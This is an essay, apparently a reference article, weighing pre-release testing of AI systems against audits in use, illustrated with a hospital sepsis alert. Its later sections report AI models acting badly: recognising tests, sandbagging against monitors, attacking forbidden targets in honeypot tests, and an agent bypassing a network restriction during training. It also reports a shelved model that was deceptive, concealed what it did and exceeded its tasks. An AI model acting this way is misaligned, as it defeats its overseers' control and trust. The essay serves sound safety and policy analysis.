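# Auditing AI systems in use compared with testing them before release

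## What is tested before release and what is audited in use

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do most of their safety testing before release, when they choose the questions, the data and often the people who use the system. After release, hospitals, offices and ordinary users make those choices, and some hazards (conditions of a system and its surroundings that can lead to harm) arise only then. A field audit is a systematic examination of a system in actual use against stated claims or criteria. A developer or a hospital can both test a system before release and audit it in use, but people disagree about how much can be learned from each, and so about where limited time, money and access should go.

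### Model, system, operating context

A hospital alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has two parts. One is a model, a computer program that estimates a patient's risk from measurements such as temperature, pulse and blood results. The other is software that fetches those measurements from the patient's record, compares the estimate with a threshold and puts a warning on a nurse's screen if the estimate exceeds it. Together, the model and this software make up the system.

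The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with contributions from over 100 experts, makes the same distinction between models and systems for general-purpose AI. It classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

A system's operating context is the users, tasks, workplace, data and connected systems among which it works. For the sepsis alert, this includes the night nurse and the number of patients in her care, the other alarms on the ward, how quickly the laboratory enters blood results, and whether a doctor answers the call. Two hospitals can buy the same system and have very different operating contexts. Suppose that staff on one ward enter temperatures hours late. The model calculates correctly and the software runs as designed, but the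 warning appears after the doctor has already noticed that the patient is ill. No test of the model would reveal this problem. A gross error in the model, however, would be present on every ward that used it, and a single test could catch it before it affected any patient.

The patients can differ too. If the developer built the model on records from a large city hospital and a small rural hospital installs it, the new patients may be older or have different illnesses. Such a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use is usually called distribution shift.

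### Testing before release

Pre-deployment evaluation is testing of a model or system in controlled conditions before anyone puts it to use. It comes in several forms.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, both the same for every system so that scores can be compared. For the sepsis model, the tasks could be the records of past patients that the developer kept out of the training data. The testers know which of these patients had sepsis, and they judge the model's output against this ground truth (the correct answer or real outcome).

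Red-teaming is an organised attempt by experts to make a system fail. They might test the sepsis system with a mistyped pulse, a missing blood test or a patient much younger than any in its data. For a chatbot, they look for prompts that produce harmful answers.

In a controlled study with users, researchers ask people to do set tasks and usually compare those who have the system with those who do not. For example, nurses could work through simulated cases with the alert on or off while researchers record their decisions. This brings human judgement into the test, but the researchers still pick the cases, and the nurses have no other patients waiting.

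All of this assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. That assumption is in some doubt for the newest models, because Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use (evaluation awareness).

### Deployment can begin inside the company

Deployment means putting an AI system to real work, either for the public or only inside the company that built it. Companies that build the most capable models often deploy them internally before releasing them, so testing "before release" may not be testing "before deployment". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available for access or use exclusively to the developing organisation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026)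 distinguishes internal deployment from development because the system is already performing tasks and generating value for the company.

Internal use differs from a public product in ways that matter for safety. According to Kwon and Casper, companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Companies may also let an internal system read private code, run programs on company servers or start the training of other models, permissions that no customer's chatbot has. Outsiders learn only what the company decides to disclose about internal use, without the user reports, press coverage and independent research that a public product generates.

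A company can finish its tests a week before the public launch and still be months late, if its staff have been working with the model since spring. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI described pausing access to a model after limited internal use revealed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. That counts as evidence from deployment, although the model was not yet a public product. Similarly, a hospital whose data team writes a sepsis alert and runs it on the hospital's wards never releases anything, but the alert still affects patients.

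The meaning of "deploy" also matters in law. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Kwon and Casper think the EU AI Act's provisions on systems "put into service" for a company's "own use" suggest that the Act covers internal deployment, while *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open.

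### Audit, in-context review, monitoring

The terms for examining AI systems in use are inconsistent. In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen describes how her team at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil society organisation, reviewed many assessment efforts in industry, academia and government. People used "audit", "red teaming", "evaluation" and "impact assessment" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities. "Red teaming" could mean an open-ended search for unknown risks or a test of one known line of attack. To tell assessments apart, Bogen suggests asking how broad each one is and how independent the assessors are. New York City's Local Law 144, for instance, requires independent audits of automated hiring tools on a specific measure of bias. These audits allow comparison between employers, but Bogen thinks they are poorly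 suited to finding new forms of discrimination.

An examination counts as an audit when it applies a standard set beforehand. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against predefined standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. Bengio and colleagues also count reviews that an organisation carries out on itself, so independence is a matter of degree. A predefined standard is harder to do without than independence, as shown by a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts how the news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false alarms that disadvantaged Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different test of fairness,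 calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same rate of reoffending in every group. The two sides could reach opposite verdicts from the same data because nobody had settled the criterion first.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) acknowledges that there is still no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing the most capable general-purpose systems. Auditors therefore have to write some of the criteria themselves before they can apply them.

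Suppose the vendor of the sepsis alert claims it warns staff hours before they would otherwise have acted. An auditor, ideally from outside both the vendor and the hospital, checks this claim against logs and patient records. The audit lasts for a limited period and might happen once a year or after a complaint. How much the auditor can check depends on their access, which ranges from trying inputs to reading internal documents.

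An in-context review is a field audit in which people from several professions study the system where it is used. A nurse, a statistician, a software engineer and a specialist in how people work might spend some shifts on the ward together. They too start from stated claims or criteria, but these can be broader, such as whether the alert helps staff treat sepsis sooner without neglecting other patients. Bogen describes a similar "focused" assessment, which examines one particular harm by combining technical investigation with study of the users and the institution. Such work is slow and needs many people, which limits how often it can be repeated.

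Monitoring is repeated or continuous measurement of a system in use. The people who run the system usually do it, and much of it is automatic. A hospital, for example, might count alerts per day or the share that nurses dismiss, and compare the counts with an earlier baseline or a threshold for action. It can learn this way that dismissals doubled in March without learning why, and someone then has to investigate.

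These distinctions are imprecise. Vadlamani and colleagues want audits that run continuously and estimate, with a stated uncertainty, the probability that a system is violating a fixed requirement. Such audits are hard to distinguish from monitoring with a pass mark.

### The NIST report on monitoring

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a survey by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In it, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) start the post-deployment period when a system enters "at least partial working operation". They define monitoring as any type of measurement in that period, "potentially" continuous, including tracking, evaluation, data collection and information gathering. This definition is broad enough to include a one-off field study and most field audits. It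 covers only an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and excludes things like economic trends or the spread of AI through society.

They give three reasons for monitoring at all:

1. to confirm that a system works reliably and as expected in real situations;
2. to track outputs that nobody foresaw, which can arise because many AI systems respond differently to the same input, or because the inputs themselves change;
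3. to notice unexpected consequences of putting a system into a new or changing context.

A laboratory can partly address the second by running the same input many times. It can address the third only if the testers have guessed the context correctly.

Rao and colleagues then divide monitoring into six categories. The examples in the middle column come from their workshops and reading, and those in the right column are hypothetical counterparts for the sepsis alert.

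| Category and its question | Example from the NIST report | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended? | Detecting when a model has become stale | Are the risk estimates still accurate after the laboratory changes a blood test? |
| Operational: does it maintain consistent service? | Measuring downtime during particular types of task | Did warnings stop overnight because of a server fault? |
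| Human factors: is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Measuring how people and AI perform together over time | Do nurses still read the warnings after six months? |
| Security: is it safe from attack and misuse? | Checking whether a model underperforms on purpose to subvert monitoring | Can an intruder alter the measurements behind the estimate? |
| Compliance: does it follow the relevant rules? | Checking that use stays within acceptable-use policies | Does the handling of patient records comply with privacy law? |
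| Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing? | Asking which side effects of use the system's operators can measure, and which they miss | Do hospitals with the alert move staff away from other patients? |

The six categories were designed to be largely separate, but they overlap. Vadlamani and colleagues have since adopted all six as audit targets, which suggests that pre-release testing and auditing use similar vocabularies.

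The team developed the categories from workshops and published papers. It began with 23 papers and a draft scheme, for which it also asked three language models to propose categories. It held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for experts from federal agencies, one for invited outside experts, and a much larger one with 157 attendees, who proposed categories before they saw the draft. The reading list grew to 87 papers, with a cutoff in June 2025. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme. No one recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes and are "near-verbatim". The report is good evidence of what practitioners found difficult in the first half of 2025, but it contains no new measurements of deployed systems and cannot be used to estimate how often they fail.

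Much of the difficulty for practitioners was knowing how to monitor. Rao and colleagues report broad agreement that monitoring is necessary, but say that best practices, validated methods and common terms are all still "nascent". One attendee complained that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others lacked trusted standards or good ground truth. In live use, ground truth may be late, expensive or never available. Measures that suit one use may be useless in another, which makes common tools harder to develop. Attendees also asked how monitoring differs from an audit, a question the report leaves open.

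Human factors made up a larger share of what people said in the workshops than of what the literature covered, while security made up a smaller share. The size of the difference means little, because the team counted individual quotations for the workshops but whole papers for the literature. Still, the team also found a wider range of unsolved problems in human factors than in the other categories, including how users change their behaviour over time and who the users are. The team cautiously suggests that the area may be underexplored. Vadlamani and colleagues similarly see no good benchmarks for audits of how people and AI interact, and no clear place to start. Such audits would look for problems such as automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

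### Where the positions part

Bogen observes that an assessment before deployment can still influence the design but may miss harms that happen only in the real world, while an outside audit after deployment comes too late for early fixes. Better definitions will not remove this dilemma. How much it matters depends on which hazards appear only in use and how serious they are compared with those a laboratory can find.

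The comparison also depends on whether laboratory results predict results in the field. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" because test performance often seems to overstate practical usefulness. A gap of steady size would be far easier to manage than an erratic one. It is also unclear what field audits can detect, since ground truth arrives late and few people have validated the methods. Medicine has long followed products and procedures after their introduction, but people disagree about how much of its practice applies to software that changes every few weeks and has no single purpose. Field audits also depend on who gets access, on what terms, and what a company or hospital must do about the findings.

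## The case for testing before release

Companies that build the most capable models, government testing institutes and people who want regulators to approve models before release all worry that some harms are too serious to learn about from experience. They are more concerned about an attack on a power grid or help with a biological weapon than about a sepsis alert that nurses ignore. A laboratory does not need to reproduce a hospital ward to be useful here, because it only needs to establish, before release, whether a model can do certain dangerous things.

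### Capability thresholds

Some developers turn this worry into a rule by setting capability thresholds, which describe abilities that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework requires safety evaluations before deployment, and its high-risk areas include cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement. Fortune (2026) describes the framework as an internal policy, so OpenAI both writes the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

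In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it can develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or if it can meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The level above is Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human intervention;
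- the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Both conditions concern what the model can do rather than who will use it, so testers can check them before release.

Supporters of approval before release can point to older industries. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, notes that carmakers crash-test cars, toymakers check for choking hazards and makers of medical devices run clinical trials. OpenAI's thresholds work in a similar way, except that no outside authority has to approve a release.

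### Harms that nobody can undo

The argument from irreversibility is that releasing a model can make permanent harm possible, and that a test can reveal the danger while the developer still controls the model.

The case for testing before release is clearest for models with published weights. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it had planned to publish, to allow more time for safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," its chief executive Sam Altman wrote, as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. If an audit of such a model in use found a serious hazard, nobody could withdraw the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw the model, although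 it cannot take back stolen files or instructions that someone has already copied.

In a related argument from safety engineering, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes resilience as the strategy of recovering from failures and adapting afterwards. Bloomfield and Rushby think this strategy suits new technologies where people can accept some failures and learn by doing, but that it does not apply directly to risks whose consequences are existential, irreversible or otherwise very serious for society.

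I think the case for testing before release depends on how much harm people can still prevent after the first failure, as well as on whether the harm is irreversible. A patient's death after a missed sepsis warning is irreversible, but the hospital can learn from it, switch off the faulty alert and protect the next patient. By contrast, a published model that helped one attacker remains available to the others. The argument also assumes that tests can find the danger, because harm from a danger they miss is just as permanent.

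### Stopping a release before anyone depends on it

Before release, a developer can delay or withhold a model with little disruption to users, who have not built their work around it and can usually keep the previous version. But if a hospital has relied on an alert for two years, removing it means changing the staff's routine and perhaps missing patients the alert would have caught.

This argument is weaker for models that stay on a company's servers. METR points out that taking a model off a public interface would end misuse by outsiders through that interface. A US bill introduced in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

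Delaying a release also has drawbacks, even if ordinary users notice few of them. Network defenders may want the withheld model to find flaws before attackers do, and the developer may lose ground to competitors. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some model work while Anthropic maintained that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two could end up on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. The company that decides whether to stop a release therefore bears much of the loss from stopping it.

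### Control and repetition

Testing before release makes it easier to identify what caused a change in a system's behavior. If a chatbot already in use gives fewer harmful answers after an update, the cause could be the new model, a new filter or a different mix of users that month. Testers can keep the tasks the same and change only the model, or keep the model and switch off the filter.

OpenAI compared two models' resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. On its set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because both models faced the same tests, easier requests cannot explain the difference, as they could if the comparison used requests from different months. However, the models differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show which change in training caused the difference.

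Testers can also give each new model the same tasks as the last one. In November 2026 OpenAI reported a test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and V8, the component that runs web-page code. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. An auditor who counted attacks by real customers could not make that comparison, because customers would have different targets and skills.

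### Provoking a dangerous ability on purpose

Months of logs may contain no cyberattack simply because no customer attempted one, so an auditor could not conclude from them that the model was incapable of an attack. Before release, testers can ask the model to attack a target they control.

Before release, testers can also tempt a model to misbehave. OpenAI built a "honeypot" test that gives the model a very hard task and an opportunity to break into the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving it. The idea came from a July 2026 incident in which agents running a cyber evaluation compromised another company's systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of tests that simulated the original setting, while GPT-6 Astra never tried. Stopping the safeguards from intervening let the testers see what the model itself would do, whereas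 a customer normally sees the model and its safeguards together.

According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks. These attacks reach a victim through software or suppliers it relies on. AISI ran the tests in simulation and attacked no real systems.

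Together, the two results suggest that provoking a model is a better way to learn what it can do than what it tends to do. If a model breaks into a test machine, it clearly can. Whether it would do so unprompted seems to depend heavily on the scenario, and a reassuring result in one scenario is weak evidence about another.

### GPT-6 Astra: restricted access

In 2026 OpenAI twice changed a release because of its own tests. The first case began on August 7, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then unreleased. In later tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how well models turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the benchmark material might have been in Astra's training data (contamination), so it assembled a new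 set of 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts then directed Astra at a browser and an operating system, both well protected. For the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to full control.

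On September 1 OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, its first model to be rated that high. By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections. It decided to release Astra but to limit the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and to widen access for defenders later. It also added monitoring that can stop a task if the model seems to exceed its authority. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned these safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. The test results thus led OpenAI to restrict who could use certain abilities rather than withhold the whole model.

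The evidence for the Critical designation comes from OpenAI, which also built one of the main tests. The threshold refers to "many" protected systems, while the public summary describes expert attacks on one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI used some judgement in deciding that the threshold had been met. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does include outside evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research of the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend).

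I find OpenAI's claims about the danger more believable than its claims about its safeguards. A company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a problem that forces it to restrict its product, though it may benefit somewhat from a reputation for powerful models. It has a strong commercial reason to conclude that its safeguards are good enough for release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: no release

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on September 28 that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

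Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users about its work. Jain also described a trade-off with "model laziness", a tendency to make less effort when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to weigh the benefit of a more persistent model against the risk that it would persist in unauthorised ways.

This evidence is less detailed than the evidence on GPT-6 Astra. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but that the Wall Street Journal did not identify them. The published accounts also don't give scores or a pass mark.

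The missing pass mark became more important on November 17, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that this came nearly two months after the company scrapped the earlier update, GPT-6.1. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. That sounds close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 reports its work better than the shelved model did, or whether OpenAI accepted a fault in November that it had refused to accept in September. The episode shows that an internal test can stop a launch, but outsiders cannot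 use it to check whether OpenAI set the right standard for release.

### Risk that begins before release

Some people who favour testing think that public release is the wrong dividing line. METR made this argument in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. A crash test makes sense because a car mainly endangers people once it is on the road. A powerful model can endanger the public while it is still on the developer's servers:

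- Thieves could steal the weights.
- Employees could misuse a model that the public does not know exists.
- The model itself could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers, perhaps even during training.

A test just before launch comes too late to address any of these risks. METR prefers to compare AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strict security begins long before deployment.

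Others have since taken up the concern, including Stix and colleagues and Kwon and Casper in their work on internal deployment, and METR has continued to pursue it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes an exercise in which a red-teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic, working out how a malicious version of its model Claude might start an unauthorised deployment there. OpenAI now accepts much of the point, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls for stronger monitoring, alignment and containment "across all stages of the training process".

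On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. No test of the finished model could have prevented this, because the model was still in training.

METR itself recommends testing earlier. At a minimum, it wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It also wants them to forecast what a model will be able to do and not to develop models that their safeguards could not handle. OpenAI has moved some of its tests earlier. For GPT-6 Astra, it introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", which a model must pass before staff can work with it. Infobae reports that OpenAI assessed GPT-6.2 Astra's behaviour before expanding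 the model's internal use in its programming tool Codex. OpenAI also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can halt them.

Earlier testing answers only part of the objection. Further training can change a model, so an early result may soon be out of date. Before training begins, there is no model to test, so developers have to rely on forecasts. Testing also does not prevent theft. METR notes that a trained model can still be stolen even if the company stops using it, so it asks for better security alongside earlier tests. The earlier the test, the less testers know about the workplaces and connected systems in which the model will operate.

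### What this position concedes to field audits

METR calls testing before deployment probably necessary but insufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence that failures will be rare. Some results are also in doubt because models may recognize that they are being tested. Testers also have to guess how people will misuse a system. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) consider the frameworks for predicting misuse immature, especially where a model's abilities depend on its context, prompts, tools and surrounding systems.

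OpenAI's plans for Astra include a good deal of safety work after release. The company monitors the model in production, investigates new jailbreaks around the clock and expects to adjust safeguards that interrupt legitimate work. How often the safeguards do this depends on what people ask of the model, which a laboratory can only estimate. Someone who supports strict testing before release can therefore accept that field audits are better for finding hazards specific to a particular workplace and for checking whether safeguards work with real users.

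Supporters of testing before release do not have to accept a year of use without incidents as proof that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They also do not have to agree that a developer may release a model at the Critical level and rely on audits to discover what goes wrong. For the gravest risks, Bloomfield and Rushby would use resilience methods to detect near misses, so that people can impose controls before a system reaches a critical stage of development or deployment. OpenAI did something similar with its honeypot test, which used a real incident to test the next model.

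## The case for auditing in the place of use

OpenAI's honeypot test recreated something that had already gone wrong. People who want more auditing in the place of use think many hazards are discovered only after something goes wrong, because nobody knew beforehand what to test for. These people include safety engineers, researchers who study technology in society, measurement scientists and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that works on data and AI. They generally want testing before release as well, but they doubt that a good result shows the system will be safe when a hospital, an employer or a police force uses it.

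### Safety as a property of the whole system

System safety is a branch of engineering that studies accidents in settings that depend on software, such as aviation and health care. *System safety engineering* (2014) discusses a book by Nancy Leveson, one of the field's pioneers, in which she wrote, "Safety is a system property, not a component property." Her "system" includes all the people, procedures and machines involved, and so covers the operating context as well as the software. Leveson also told the trade magazine Control that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed". Such accidents result from the overall design and how the parts interact.

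*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An unreliable part can be harmless if something else catches its errors, and a part that never breaks can still do damage because of how people use its output.

Suppose a hospital buys a model that ranks scans by urgency. Its radiologists read 100 scans a day, 100 new ones arrive, and 50 are always waiting. When staff read the scans in order of arrival, each patient waited about half a day. Now they start at the top of the model's list, and a patient with a brain bleed gets a reading within minutes, as the vendor promised. The 50 scans left over each evening are those the model ranked least urgent, and most of the next day's arrivals go ahead of them. Some wait for weeks, including one showing a small tumour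 that doctors could have treated easily when the patient came in.

The model ranked the scans correctly, since a slow tumour is less urgent than a bleed, and the radiologists followed their instructions. The monthly figures may even improve if they include only the scans that someone has read. The hospital can fix the problem without changing the model, by requiring staff to read every scan within three days. Dobbe calls such a rule a constraint, and recommends identifying the constraints that keep the whole arrangement safe and making sure someone enforces them.

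Predictive policing, one of Dobbe's real cases, is similar. Developers can adjust a crime-prediction model until its outputs meet some measure of fairness. But if officers keep making more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, those arrests become data for the next version of the model, and the bias returns.

None of this shows that an auditor has to visit the hospital. An engineer who knew about the backlog could simulate it in an afternoon. Leveson's own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, can begin while a system is still being designed. The case for field audits therefore needs a second claim, either that nobody can describe the whole arrangement well enough before release or that it will change afterwards.

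According to Dobbe, people who work with a system depart from its designers' procedures because of time, financial or political pressure, or because experience has taught them a safer way. Jens Rasmussen, another pioneer of system safety, concluded after decades of research that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, particularly when pressure to cut costs dominates. For example, the radiology department might lose a post because its waiting times appear to have improved. The model would still be as accurate as when it passed its tests, but the queue would be growing. Audits, as Dobbe describes them, check whether the constraints still hold in operation and whether the reasoning behind the design was right.

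### Capability, human interaction and wider effects

Most safety tests of AI examine a system's parts. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, all then at Google DeepMind, trace this approach to industries that handled hazardous materials in tightly controlled settings. Engineers there could study how each part might fail and add up the results. The researchers think this method doesn't work where people and software interact freely. They propose three layers of evaluation, each covering more of the context than the last.

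The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including its outputs and training data. The human interaction layer covers how the system affects people who use it or see its output, and whether it works for them in a real setting. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment, some of which appear only when large numbers of people use a system.

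For misinformation, a capability test can measure how often a chatbot makes false statements, but researchers must study people to learn whether they believe those statements. Belief depends on who is reading and on how the application labels its answers. Damage to public trust also depends on whether a society has fact-checkers and other sources that people accept. A chatbot with a low error rate could therefore mislead more people than one with a higher error rate if its users trusted it more.

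The scheme also applies to the most serious risks, such as dangerous biological information. A capability test checks whether the model will produce such information. At the second layer, researchers could measure how likely someone using the model as a laboratory assistant is to make a dangerous compound by accident, or how many obstacles a malicious user faces. At the third, they could model how a new biological hazard might spread.

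Weidinger and colleagues repeatedly say that the layers are not stages. Psychologists can study over-reliance on a chatbot before its release, and economists can forecast the chatbot's effects from comparable technologies. Only part of the work at the second and third layers needs a system in real use, so the framework supports field audits less directly than its emphasis on context suggests.

Few researchers had done such work by October 2023, when Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the evaluations they knew of. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of December 2023, less than 6% of evaluations of generative AI accounted for how people interact with it, and less than 10% considered wider context. These figures are nearly three years old and don't cover work that companies did not publish.

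Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, divide the subject by effects. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs, such as a wrong answer or a toxic sentence. Second-order effects are the longer-term results of using the system, such as changes in how people work. Third-order effects are broader changes that follow from the role of AI in society. The group, which includes measurement scientists from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, matches four families of methods to the effects they can measure:

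| Method | Effects | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | First-order | How often does the system give the most accurate or relevant answer? |
| Testing and evaluation | First- and second-order | Do users get any value from its summaries? |
| Verification and validation | First- and second-order | Does it classify output as the vendor claims? |
| Programme evaluation | Second- and third-order | Do AI assistants improve the quality of work? |

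Benchmarking is done entirely on computers. The two middle methods can also be used in a laboratory or in the real setting. Programme evaluation, which people have long used to judge whether a policy or project works, has to be done in one of those two settings. For the hospital's scans, a benchmark could measure how well the model's ranking agrees with that of experts. Finding out whether patients get treatment sooner would require programme evaluation, however much the benchmark improved.

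Field testing, one of the methods Schwartz and colleagues recommend, falls between a laboratory test and a field audit. Hundreds or thousands of people use an AI system over several sessions, for days or weeks, while researchers observe how they use it. Where possible, the researchers randomly assign people to different versions. The test takes place in a protected environment, so a company can run it before release. Researchers could discover this way that people gradually stop checking a system's answers, but they would not discover the backlog of scans unless someone had thought to include one.

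### Using what happens after release

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues call for an "evaluation science". They say a science has testable theories, instruments that give consistent results, and findings that hold outside the experiment, and that its practitioners keep refining their measurements. They contrast this with benchmarks that researchers build quickly and expect to be of little use after a few months.

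The case for auditing AI systems in use draws three lessons from older fields: measure what matters in real use, keep revising the measures, and build institutions that can do both. The car industry first blamed accidents on drivers and responded with driver education, licences and laws against drunk driving. Accidents kept rising, so attention moved to seat belts and car design, and engineers began to measure "crashworthiness", how well a car protects people in a crash. European regulators later widened the idea to include pedestrians and cyclists, whose safety was not measured by tests under the first definition.

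One proposal for AI is to compare results from before and after release and use the differences to correct the earlier tests. Suppose a model writes code that runs properly, but monitoring shows that users often misunderstand the code and apply it wrongly. Developers can add a test of how readable the code is and run it on the next model before release. This may be the best practical argument for field audits, because one finding can improve tests for many later systems. For this to work, auditors must report findings in enough detail for others to build tests from them.

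### What users and affected people know

Another argument for auditing in the place of use is that people there may learn of failures before the vendor does. In the hypothetical hospital, the clerk who answers calls from patients asking for their results would probably notice the problem first. The vendor has the model's accuracy figures but no reason to contact the clerk.

The National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), a record of a US workshop held in June 2024, includes an example from Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley. A call centre automated its easier calls to save effort. Workers then had only difficult calls, without the breaks that the easy ones had given them, and their stress and anxiety increased. This would have happened even if the software had answered every easy call perfectly. Banks wanted employers to involve workers early in the design.

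According to Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), even developers who consult frontline workers and community members seldom let them help design the measurements, and the results can be misleading. Holstein would ask experts in the work to define success before anyone builds an AI tool.

Different groups also know different things about an AI system in use. In *Safe beyond sale*, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop (2024) distinguish four: companies that host models, companies that build applications on them, users, and people whose lives the applications affect. A host may know which businesses use its model without knowing what happens to their customers. A job applicant rejected because of a biased screening tool knows about the rejection but cannot compare it with the other applications.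 Stein and Dunlop therefore want companies to share information about use and incidents with regulators and outside researchers. They also acknowledge the danger to privacy and political freedom if governments scan people's conversations with AI.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a US free-speech organisation, gives another reason not to leave the search for hazards to companies. It draws on the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who found that routines that make a firm efficient can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants it to find.

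This evidence consists mostly of cases and professional judgements. It makes it plausible that users notice failures that developers miss, but it doesn't show how often. Users are not neutral either, since workers may have good reasons to dislike a system that works well. Many affected people also do not know that AI was involved. At the workshop, Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society described a New York City chatbot that gave businesses wrong information about the law, which put employees' and tenants' rights at risk. To protect themselves, those people would have had to know which law a business was breaking and file a complaint. Dobbe mentions further obstacles to reporting: confusing forms, no response, and fear that a report will be used against the person who made it. Auditors therefore have to ask users directly, because complaints alone leave out much of what users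 know.

### Objections and replies

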